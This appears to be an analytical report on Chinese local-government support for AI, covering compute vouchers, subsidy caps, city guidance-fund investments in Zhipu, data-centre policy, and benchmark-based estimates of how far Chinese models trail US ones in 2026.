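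Shanghai checks whether firms applying for subsidies use the chips they rent. Applicants must submit computer logs that record when each job started and stopped, and reviewers can ask to see any entry, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The sample form shows a firm that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used them 88 per cent of the time. One of its jobs, called "llamapro", trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The name suggests an adapted Llama model.

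The sample forms also list Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Officials evidently expected some firms to claim for chips that the United States restricts, but the forms don't prove that any firm did.

Firms can use Shenzhen's "training vouchers" to pay part of their bill at a data centre on the city's list of approved suppliers. The data centre later redeems the vouchers with the city's innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2026). This helps start-ups with little cash, because the data centre waits for the money instead of the firm.

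Other places restrict the choice of data centre differently. Hangzhou's measures, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), cover centres that fit the city's construction plan and suppliers that take part in its matching scheme. Beijing's city-wide rules, *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), exclude any hardware that national authorities have called insecure or advised against. The rules don't list specific chips, but this clause could exclude Nvidia's H20 because Chinese regulators have questioned its security.

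### Reconciling 10, 30 and 80 per cent

Published figures for the subsidies differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, gives an average of 10 to 30 per cent of a purchase and 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation. Tom's Hardware reports that Shanghai pays up to 80 per cent.

Under Shanghai's official measures, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), the city pays up to 30 per cent of the rent. For young and small firms, the city and district together can pay up to 100 per cent for at most a year. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), mentions only the 30 per cent. The measures contain no 80 per cent rate, but some firms may well have received it, because the operator of one of the city's sites for AI start-ups recommends a rate for each tenant.

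The table compares official maximum rates. The last column gives the spending at which a firm reaches the cap and gets no support for further rental.

| Place | Maximum share of rent | Cap per firm (yuan) | Spending at the cap (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, whole city | 10–50%, by category | 300,000–30 million | 3–60 million |
| Beijing E-Town | 30% | 20 million | 67 million |
| Shanghai | 30%, or 100% with district money | none stated | – |
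| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for start-ups | 10 million | 20 or 17 million |
| Hangzhou | 30% on Chinese chips, 20% on others | 8 million | 27 or 40 million |
| Wenzhou | 30% on Chinese chips, 10% on others | 500,000 | 1.7 or 5 million |
| Guangzhou's Baiyun district | 10%, or 15% for small firms | 10 million | 100 or 67 million |

Quanzhou, in Fujian province, refunds 30 per cent of fees for AI cloud services but caps the refund at 100,000 yuan, according to the city government (泉州市人民政府). Baiyun's 10 per cent is worth more to any firm that spends over a million yuan a year, which is also the minimum spending to qualify for its ordinary rate.

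Governments may also pay less than the maximum. Under *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, which took effect in August 2026, Jiangxi province offers up to 20 per cent, capped at 1 million yuan. It cuts the rate if claims exceed the annual budget. If valid claims came to 50 million yuan and the budget were 30 million, each firm's rate would fall from 20 per cent to 12. A firm cannot know its discount when it signs the rental contract, so the subsidy gives it less reason to rent more.

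### What a voucher can buy

The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. At the rent of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, the larger sum buys:

$200,000 ÷ $2 = 100,000 chip-hours

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, so the voucher would cover about 3.6 per cent of that run. It would cover a much larger share of the computing needed to adapt a finished model, and would have been just enough to turn the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model into a reasoning model.

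At a refund rate of 30 per cent, a firm must first spend about $667,000 renting chips to get $200,000 back. This buys about 333,000 chip-hours, for which the firm pays $467,000 after the refund. A firm that can't spend that much gets a smaller refund, and one that owns its chips gets none.

Beijing's highest cap is far higher, at 30 million yuan (about $4.3 million). That would buy 2.2 million chip-hours, nearly four-fifths of what V3's training used. Only "new-type" research institutions working on subjects such as AI agents, robotics and AI for science can claim it. They must at least match the subsidy with non-public money, because Beijing limits all public support, national and local, to half the cost of a contract. They would also need many more chip-hours for the experiments that precede a large run.

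The subsidies are small compared with what established developers spend. In July 2026 Shanghai announced subsidies of up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) for firms that rent computing for industrial AI, according to Yicai Global (2026). That is 4 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax, a Shanghai company, spent on research computing in a year. The compute vouchers in Shanghai's 2025 measures total 600 million yuan, less than 1 per cent of what Tencent invested in 2025.

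Computing vouchers can help a start-up fine-tune a model, a university group train a small one, or a software firm run someone else's, but they cannot increase the number of advanced chips in China. When chips are scarce, the extra demand may raise the price of renting them, in which case data-centre owners keep part of the subsidy.

### Paying more for Chinese chips

Several cities use vouchers to steer firms towards Chinese hardware. In Hangzhou, a firm pays 70 per cent of the rent on Chinese chips and 80 per cent on others. The Chinese chips are then the better buy as long as the same work costs no more than:

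0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.14

times as much on them before the subsidy. In Wenzhou, which refunds 30 and 10 per cent, they can cost 29 per cent more. A Hangzhou draft plan, 杭州市 (2025), would combine city and national vouchers to refund 45 per cent on Chinese chips and 25 per cent on others, which raises the margin to 36 per cent.

These margins could determine which chips a firm chooses if it runs a common model for its customers. They would matter less to a firm training a large model, because Ascend chips are weaker at training. The caps also limit the effect, since Wenzhou refunds at most 500,000 yuan.

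### Guidance funds

A guidance fund buys shares in companies to draw private capital into industries the government favours. Many governments put money into a "fund of funds", which invests in smaller funds run by professional managers. Private investors also contribute to the smaller funds, so the government can influence more money than it provides. Shanghai's 2025 measures describe such an arrangement, with the national AI fund and a city fund of funds investing alongside district funds and private investors in small, young firms.

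China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) reports that Hangzhou aimed to build a 100-billion-yuan ($13.9 billion) AI fund by the end of 2025. In the draft plan, that figure is the combined size of all the city's industry funds that invest in AI, and it may include private money and money not yet invested. It is 400 times Hangzhou's yearly voucher budget of 250 million yuan, but the two sums are not directly comparable because the funds invest to make a profit, while firms do not have to repay vouchers.

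Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019. They found that five had some state ownership and that the average state shareholding across the 15 was just 6.17 per cent. The state can still influence a company through board seats or a "golden share", often about 1 per cent of the equity, which carries special rights such as a veto over major decisions. The list predates the boom in language models and omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, so the average is a poor guide to the newer developers.

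### Data centres and cheap electricity

Governments count computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. One EFLOPS equals about 1,000 H100s if the counts refer to 16-bit arithmetic, which the plans do not always specify. Guangdong's targets were 40 EFLOPS for 2025 and 60 for 2027. Shanghai had already passed 120 by February 2026, about 8 per cent of the national total, according to China Securities Journal's *上海智算产业向高质量要生产力* (2026). The city aims for 200 by 2027, with more than 70 per cent under Chinese control, according to its *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025).

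Shanghai's computing capacity is nominally equal to about 120,000 H100s, but the total combines chips of different makes and ages in many separate buildings, so a developer cannot use them together for one large training run.

Some centres are public, such as the Guangzhou AI Public Compute Center, which Guangdong has promised in its plan to expand. Governments also help private owners build them. Hangzhou pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest rate on loans for approved data centres, capped at half the interest and at 10 million yuan a year for each company. On a loan of 400 million yuan at 3 per cent, the city would pay 6 million of the 12 million yuan in yearly interest. Shanghai pays up to 10 per cent of the construction cost of facilities that use Chinese technology.

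Cheap electricity is the main attraction of inland provinces. Cheng and Lim describe how Guizhou, in the south-west, offered low-cost power and land, and Tencent and Alibaba Cloud built data centres there. Chongqing plans to draw on computing centres in energy-rich Xinjiang to reach 100 EFLOPS by 2027, according to *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that could halve the electricity bills of large data centres that used Chinese chips.

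Even a 50 per cent discount on electricity only modestly reduces the cost of computing on Nvidia chips. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 8 US cents an hour, or 4 per cent of a $2 hourly rent, so halving the electricity price saves 2 per cent of the rent. The discount matters more for Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

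### Rewards and public customers

Many cities reward firms for reaching particular goals. A developer must register a chatbot with the national internet regulator before offering it to the public, and Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of the required tests. Baiyun offers up to 1 million yuan for similar milestones. Shanghai pays up to 5 million yuan for popular open-source models, while Hangzhou gives up to ten firms 200,000 to 1 million yuan each for theirs.

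Shanghai's largest offer is up to 500 million yuan ($70 million), over three to five years, for a new AI research institution led by a prominent scientist. If the institution spent all of it on chips at $2 an hour, it could buy about 35 million chip-hours, or 12 times V3's total, but it would also have to pay its staff. This is one of the few local grants that could support serious work on large models.

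Cities also subsidise AI firms' customers. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for "model vouchers", which refund up to half of what an organisation pays to use another company's model, capped at 5 million yuan. The sample forms for 2026 use MiniMax's M2.7 as an example. E-Town budgets 100 million yuan a year for a similar scheme, described in *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), with the same rate and cap. These vouchers may help model developers more than compute vouchers do, because they bring in paying users.

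Local governments can also help AI firms find customers. Zhejiang Province (浙江省) says it wants to open at least 150 new "scenarios" a year from 2026. These are real settings in which firms can try out new technology, including AI. The province expects state-owned and other leading companies to provide 100 of them. When a customer is the first to use a new piece of AI software, Shanghai pays up to 30 per cent of the contract, with a limit of 20 million yuan.

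A government can also help a firm by granting permits. Cheng and Lim describe how Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis in 2022, before any national law settled who would be liable for an accident. By 2024, Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city. One hit a pedestrian that year, and Wuhan's light regulation came under scrutiny.

### Idle data centres during a chip shortage

Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese data centres run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, without saying how many. Yet Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud business, said in a China Securities Journal interview (2026) that the company had long been short of computing power. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3 per cent more than the year before and less than it had planned, mainly because it could not buy enough GPUs.

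Both accounts can be true, because idle chips are often the wrong type or in the wrong place. The government research institute 中国信息通信研究院 blames this mismatch on incompatible chips spread across regions, slow networks and poor matching of supply and demand, and warns in its *智能算力服务研究报告（2026 年）* (2026) that these problems increasingly hold the industry back. Tong said the distance between a customer's data and the chips also matters.

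Low use makes computing expensive. If a data centre has fixed costs of $1 for every chip-hour it could sell but sells only a quarter of them, it must charge $4 an hour to break even. Vouchers can bring in customers, but a city may then be subsidising both the data centre's construction and its use. Cities are also trying to share capacity through public platforms that direct users to idle chips. Shanghai's platform manages nearly 20 EFLOPS, about a sixth of the city's total.

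### Duplication and debt

Competition between local governments encourages them all to back the same industries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares the AI subsidies with earlier ones for steel, solar panels and electric cars, when rival local governments spent heavily to build up leading companies in their own areas. According to the People's Daily, President Xi Jinping asked at a conference in July 2025 whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

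The central government has also tried to restrict guidance funds. In January 2025 the State Council's general office told local governments not to create investment funds to attract companies to their area, and told counties to strictly limit new funds. Hangzhou, a rich city, published its 100-billion-yuan target a few months later. The guidance did not forbid the city from creating funds for other purposes, but the target shows that local ambitions remained high.

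Many local governments carry heavy debts, and in late 2024 the central government announced a 10-trillion-yuan package to help them refinance. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects inland and smaller cities to face the most pressure to cut AI subsidies, especially if returns are slow. Vouchers add little financial risk because their budgets are small and governments can reduce them each year. Data centres are riskier because a city that borrows to build one must repay the loan even if the chips sit idle or become obsolete.

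### What can be attributed to subsidies

Cheng and Lim studied how the state invests in, regulates and buys from AI firms, but did not try to measure the results. They discuss earlier research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that AI firms with police and other public-security contracts later innovated more than firms with other government contracts, including in commercial products. Beraja and colleagues attribute much of this to the government data the firms got through the contracts.

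Cheng and Lim doubt that explanation. In one contract they examined, a facial-recognition company had to return all the data and delete its own copies. They suggest that firms innovated because they had to adapt their products and had public money to do it. They cite only a few contracts and interviews, and concede that firms might have informal access to data.

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) studied subsidies to listed Chinese companies between 2007 and 2018 and found that companies with larger subsidies did not become more productive afterwards, even when the money was meant for research. Their data predate compute vouchers and leave out unlisted start-ups, the firms that vouchers mainly serve.

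Firms that received the vouchers probably had better prospects from the start, because a firm qualifies by spending its own money on computing. Comparing them with firms that did not receive vouchers therefore can't by itself show how much the vouchers helped. Similarly, Hangzhou offers generous subsidies and is home to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's early money came from a hedge fund.

A better test would use the eligibility rules. In one of Beijing's categories, a project qualifies only if its computing contracts total at least 20 million yuan. Researchers could compare firms just above that line with firms just below it, which should otherwise be similar. They would need data on both groups and would have to check whether firms had enlarged their contracts to qualify.

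## University spin-outs and their local backers

A city can contribute far more to a frontier developer by buying shares than by issuing compute vouchers, which cover a small part of the developer's costs. In 2025, funds from five cities invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company spun out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and now known as Z.ai. Zhipu already had strong models and wealthy private investors by then. Public institutions had helped much earlier by employing its founders and paying for some of their research.

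### Spin-outs and companies founded by graduates

A true spin-out takes technology or staff from a university laboratory. Its founders are often professors who keep their university posts, and the laboratory may continue to work with the company. A company founded by graduates draws only on the skills and contacts they gained at university. The state can claim more credit for a spin-out, because China's leading universities are public and public money has paid for some of the spin-out's early research. The state may have contributed little more to a graduates' company than the founders' education.

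### Zhipu's origins

Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted in AI Proem's *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax's IPOs* that the company "originated from Tsinghua University's data mining group, THUDM." Tang Jie, a professor in that group, had built AMiner, a database of researchers and their papers. Zhipu began in June 2019 to commercialise such work, which explains its registered English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

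The company and the laboratory kept building models together. Tsinghua researchers led the work on GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters, and Zhipu paid for the computing. Training took about two months on 768 A100 chips and finished in early July 2022. Less than two months later, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 to China, and the October rules extended that requirement to every seller. ChatGLM-6B followed in March 2023 and was small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card.

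Computing soon became Zhipu's largest expense. It rose from 17 per cent of research costs in 2022 to 72 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, which draws on the company's prospectus. China Innovation Watch puts the computing bill for those six months at 1.145 billion yuan.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Several founders first worked on large models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the institute where Premier Li Qiang heard the warning about Llama. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed its founding in November 2018, according to *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (Jiang, 2024). The academy released Wudao in 2021, which Jiang calls China's first large language model. Tang led the project. Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, and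 Liu Zhiyuan, who co-founded ModelBest, also worked on it.

The academy brought together researchers from several universities and gave them more computing power than an ordinary university laboratory could afford. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, played a similar role in 2021, when its cluster of 2,048 Ascend chips was used to train Huawei's PanGu-α model. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, researchers on these projects learned how to pretrain models across many chips, which they would not have learned by adapting Llama.

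It is hard to say how much the academy helped the founders. They were already accomplished researchers, and Yang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. But Wudao gave them a chance to build large models when few Chinese investors would have funded the work.

### Five cities in five months

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts US exports to it. Zhang (2025) attributes the listing to Zhipu's role in advancing China's AI capabilities. Zhipu could still rent chips that Chinese cloud companies already owned. Its five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies, and every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

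DeepSeek released R1 the same month, and cities began competing to back AI start-ups. The amounts below come from Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*, Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* and DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*.

| Date in 2025 | City | State investors | Reported amount (yuan) |
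|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hangzhou | Hangzhou City Investment Group's industrial fund, Shangcheng Capital | More than 1 billion, for the whole round |
| March | Zhuhai | Huafa Group | 500 million |
| March | Chengdu | Chengdu Hi-Tech Industrial Development Zone | 300 million |
| April | Beijing | The city's AI industry fund | 200 million |
| July | Shanghai | Pudong Venture Capital Group, Zhangjiang Group | 1 billion |

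The announced total is about 3 billion yuan, but Zhipu's accounts suggest that less had arrived by the end of 2025. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* counts investors' redeemable shares as a liability, which grew by 3.4 billion yuan that year. About 0.9 billion of the increase came from a higher valuation of the investors' claims, leaving roughly 2.5 billion of new money from all investors. Some of the announced money may have come later or gone into local ventures instead of the parent company.

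Even 2.5 billion yuan would have paid for about 13 months of Zhipu's computing at the rate the company was spending in early 2025. Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan from investors before its listing, according to its prospectus, and 2.5 billion yuan was close to 30 per cent of that.

### Ownership, losses and the Hong Kong listing

The shares that Zhipu issued in 2025 made up about 10 per cent of its total by December. The five cities therefore bought at most about a tenth of the company that year, unless they also bought shares from earlier investors. This fits the pattern Cheng and Lim describe, in which the state usually holds a minority stake and leaves daily management to the founders.

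The founders kept the largest share. According to the prospectus, a group of founders who have agreed to vote together, including Tang, held 33 per cent before the listing and 30 per cent after it. The chairman, Liu Debing, held 20.8 per cent at the listing, according to etnet's *Company Information*. The board included Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor.

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but it spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and lost 4.72 billion. The loss includes an increase of 0.9 billion yuan in investors' claims and 0.6 billion in share awards to staff, neither of which used cash. Excluding these and listing costs, the loss was 3.18 billion yuan, more than four times revenue.

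Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised HK$5.0 billion ($640 million) before expenses. Its shares rose on the first day, valuing it at HK$55.5 billion, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It planned to spend 70 per cent of the net proceeds on developing models. In June it announced a second listing in Shanghai to raise 15 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). That would be five times the total the five cities had announced in 2025.

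### What a city asks in return

The investment contracts are not public, but announcements give some idea of what the cities wanted. After Hangzhou's investment, Zhipu said it would emphasize supporting businesses in Zhejiang province and the Yangtze River Delta, according to Verdict's *China's Zhipu AI raises $137m*. Chengdu wanted to create the first major AI model in Sichuan, its province. Neither statement promises a specific number of jobs or amount of local spending.

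Guidance funds have often set firmer terms. A city may require a fund's managers to invest a multiple of the city's contribution in local companies. If the city puts in 100 million yuan and sets the multiple at 1.5, the managers must invest 150 million locally. An outside company can often help meet the quota by opening a subsidiary in the city, so several cities can each gain jobs and tax revenue from one Beijing company. There is no public evidence that Zhipu accepted such a quota.

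According to Zhipu's accounts, investors in 2025 received redemption rights, which let them demand their money back in agreed circumstances, commonly if a company fails to list in time. Until these rights ended with Zhipu's listing, the city funds had more protection than ordinary shareholders, and Zhipu had a strong reason to list quickly.

Cities also hope to make money. If the estimate of 2.5 billion yuan is right, Zhipu's new investors paid about 61 yuan a share in 2025. Zhipu listed at HK$116.20 a share, or about 105 yuan. A district of Nantong, a city near Shanghai, had also put money into Zhipu through a small fund of funds. The Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) presents the listing as the fund's first success of this kind. Beijing also gained prestige. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) claims the listing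 put the city at the forefront of the global race in large models.

Public contracts benefit the company more than the city. ChinaTalk reports that telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, and other public-sector customers provided 43 per cent of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own computers in the first nine months of 2025. If that share held for the whole year, these customers paid about 230 million yuan, equal to nearly a third of Zhipu's total revenue but only 7 per cent of its research spending. No published source links a particular contract to a city's investment.

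Cities can also invest in younger companies through one they already back. Jiang reports in *Zhipu, one of China's AI tigers, raises US$210 million* that Zhipu's own venture fund raised 1.5 billion yuan from investors including a Beijing district's fund and a firm tied to Hangzhou's state investment group.

### Other university and institute companies

ModelBest, also a true spin-out, came out of Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory in 2022. Its founders included Liu Zhiyuan, a professor there. It specialises in models that are small enough to run on phones and in cars and need far less computing power than Zhipu's. Beijing's AI industry fund joined a ModelBest funding round in 2024, a year before it invested in Zhipu, but ModelBest also had private backers, including Huawei.

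Moonshot is better described as a company founded by graduates than as a university spin-out. Yang Zhilin started it in 2023 with other Tsinghua graduates, but it did not grow out of a university laboratory as Zhipu did. Its main link to public research is Yang's training and his work on Wudao.

Spin-outs also come from state research institutes. In 2017, senior scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation started Wenge, a Beijing company that makes the YaYi models. In its draft Hong Kong prospectus, Wenge credits the institute's efforts to turn research into products and claims more than 650 business and government customers.

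iFlytek is much older. Liu Qingfeng, a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, founded it in Hefei in 1999 with colleagues from the university's speech laboratory. Investors linked to the city and to Anhui province reportedly bought about half the company soon afterwards, long before it was a national success. iFlytek is still partly state-owned. ChinaTalk, citing figures in Zhipu's prospectus, gives it the largest share of China's language-model market in 2024, with 9.4 per cent to Zhipu's 6.6. It got there largely by selling new services to its many existing customers, and the figures predate DeepSeek's rise.

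Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, funded Hangzhou-based DeepSeek with money from the High-Flyer hedge fund. The company is not a university spin-out, and no city fund backed it in its early years. *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* (Zhang, 2025) lists DeepSeek among the local companies that Hangzhou's state investors had "supported", but also describes their deal with Beijing-based Zhipu as their first investment in large models. If that is correct, their support for DeepSeek did not include buying its shares.

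### Whether state money came before success

Most of the city money came after Zhipu had succeeded technically and had been publishing large models for years. Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders, and investors had valued the company at about $3 billion in May 2024, according to The Standard's *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI*. Because the city funds chose a company that others had already tested, its later achievements are weak evidence of the funds' skill at finding talent or of what their money added.

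Zhipu received the money when it needed it, before it had commercial success. The company ended 2025 with 2.26 billion yuan in cash, less than the roughly 2.5 billion it appears to have raised from investors that year. Without the new investment, it would have had to borrow more, spend less or find other shareholders. It had 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank credit, so it might have survived on loans, although banks may have been more willing to lend to a company with state shareholders.

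Other developers reached a similar level with less help of this kind. MiniMax sought much less government money than Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk, and listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu did. Its early investors included Alibaba, Tencent and the video-game company miHoYo. DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund's profits, overtook Zhipu. Developers evidently did not need state shareholders to build a strong model, though such shareholders may have kept Zhipu competing when its research cost more than four times what it earned.

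Public research has a stronger claim to have come first. Tsinghua employed Tang's group before Zhipu existed, and the Beijing academy was funding large models in 2021, before investors had seen from ChatGPT what such models might be worth. iFlytek's early backers in Anhui also took a real risk, whereas the cities that bought stakes in Zhipu in 2025 paid far more for a much safer investment.

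## How far Chinese models trail the US frontier

Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from a few weeks to about two years. Independent tests of released models mostly show a gap of four to eight months. The estimates differ because people use different tests, compare different models and sometimes define the gap differently.

### Points and months

Analysts state the gap in two ways. They count the points between the best US and Chinese models on a test today, or the months since a US model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows both. It merges the results of many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a Chinese model 7 points behind the leader is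 about six months behind:

7 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6 months

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. At the usual pace, a gain of 5.2 points takes 4.4 months. The release dates show the same gap, since the first US model to reach K3's score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

The two methods do not always agree so well. In June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was only 3.5 points behind the best US model but 15 months behind in time. US developers had barely improved on GPT-4 in the year after its release, so a small gap in points corresponded to a long gap in time.

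Measurement error also makes K3's lag uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. US models passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so K3 could have been about three to seven months behind at release.

### The lag since 2023

The lags below are calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each row shows a model that was China's best when it came out.

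| Release | Chinese model | Score | First US model to reach it | Lag in months | Points behind the US leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 or more | 9.2 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 | 3.5 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3 | 7.6 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 | 3.0 |
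| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 | 2.7 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 8 | 6.6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 | 7.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 | 5.2 |

The lag fell sharply during 2024. Since then it has ranged from one to eight months, and neither the lag nor the gap in points has shown a clear trend. Extrapolating from short periods would have given opposite forecasts, with China ahead by now based on June 2024 to January 2025, but falling far behind based on January to December 2025.

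The table somewhat understates how far Chinese developers trail, because the lag is smallest on the day a new Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. The day before K3's release, the lag was seven months. Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for every day. It found an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

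That minimum conflicts with the one-month lag for R1 in the table. Epoch AI used an earlier set of scores and treated models within one point of each other as equal. Small changes like these can move a lag by several months, so the one-month figure deserves little weight.

Other estimates for 2026 are at the lower end. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which would correspond to seven months of progress at the usual pace, so Epoch AI's two measures differ here too. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

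### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. It combines the results with a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If M is the model's ability and D the task's difficulty, the chance of success on CAISI's scale is:

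P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − M) ÷ 400))

In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind the US frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, so the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests.

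CAISI has an institutional interest in the result, because its parent department runs the export controls. But it committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro (149.2) is also almost level with GPT-5 (150) on Epoch AI's index, which is good independent support for the eight-month estimate.

Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on that index with 151.0 and was five months behind. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model, but only among those it had evaluated.

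In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months before it, and Claude Opus 4.8, released three weeks before it.

### Public tests and private ones

The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in per cent. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CTF-Archive consists of security puzzles.

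| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming test) | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| PortBench | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| CTF-Archive | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 |

The science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models, so a comparison that relies on them will show almost no gap, even if the models differ on other tasks.

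The two programming tests are more informative. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, while the Chinese models scored 30 or more points lower on the private one. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", or their training data may have contained the test's answers. But the American Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on the private test, so tuning by Chinese companies probably explains only part of the difference. PortBench may require skills in which OpenAI's models are strong.

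Scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found scores 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

Rankings based on people's preferences have shown smaller gaps than CAISI's tests. According to Rogelberg (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that Chinese models had nearly closed the gap on Arena. Users may prefer a polished answer without noticing that it is wrong, and few test whether a model can complete several hours of work.

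### Kimi K3 in July 2026

K3 was the strongest challenge to the US lead since R1. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index. That put K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was then 12 weeks old and Claude Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old, so the index suggests a lag of two to three months.

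Epoch AI's scores also put K3 close to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Epoch estimates a longer lag because its index includes OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" models, one of which reached K3's level in March. So the two organisations largely agree about K3's capability but compare it with different US models.

Moonshot's own results were more favorable to K3. On the 35 tests it published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

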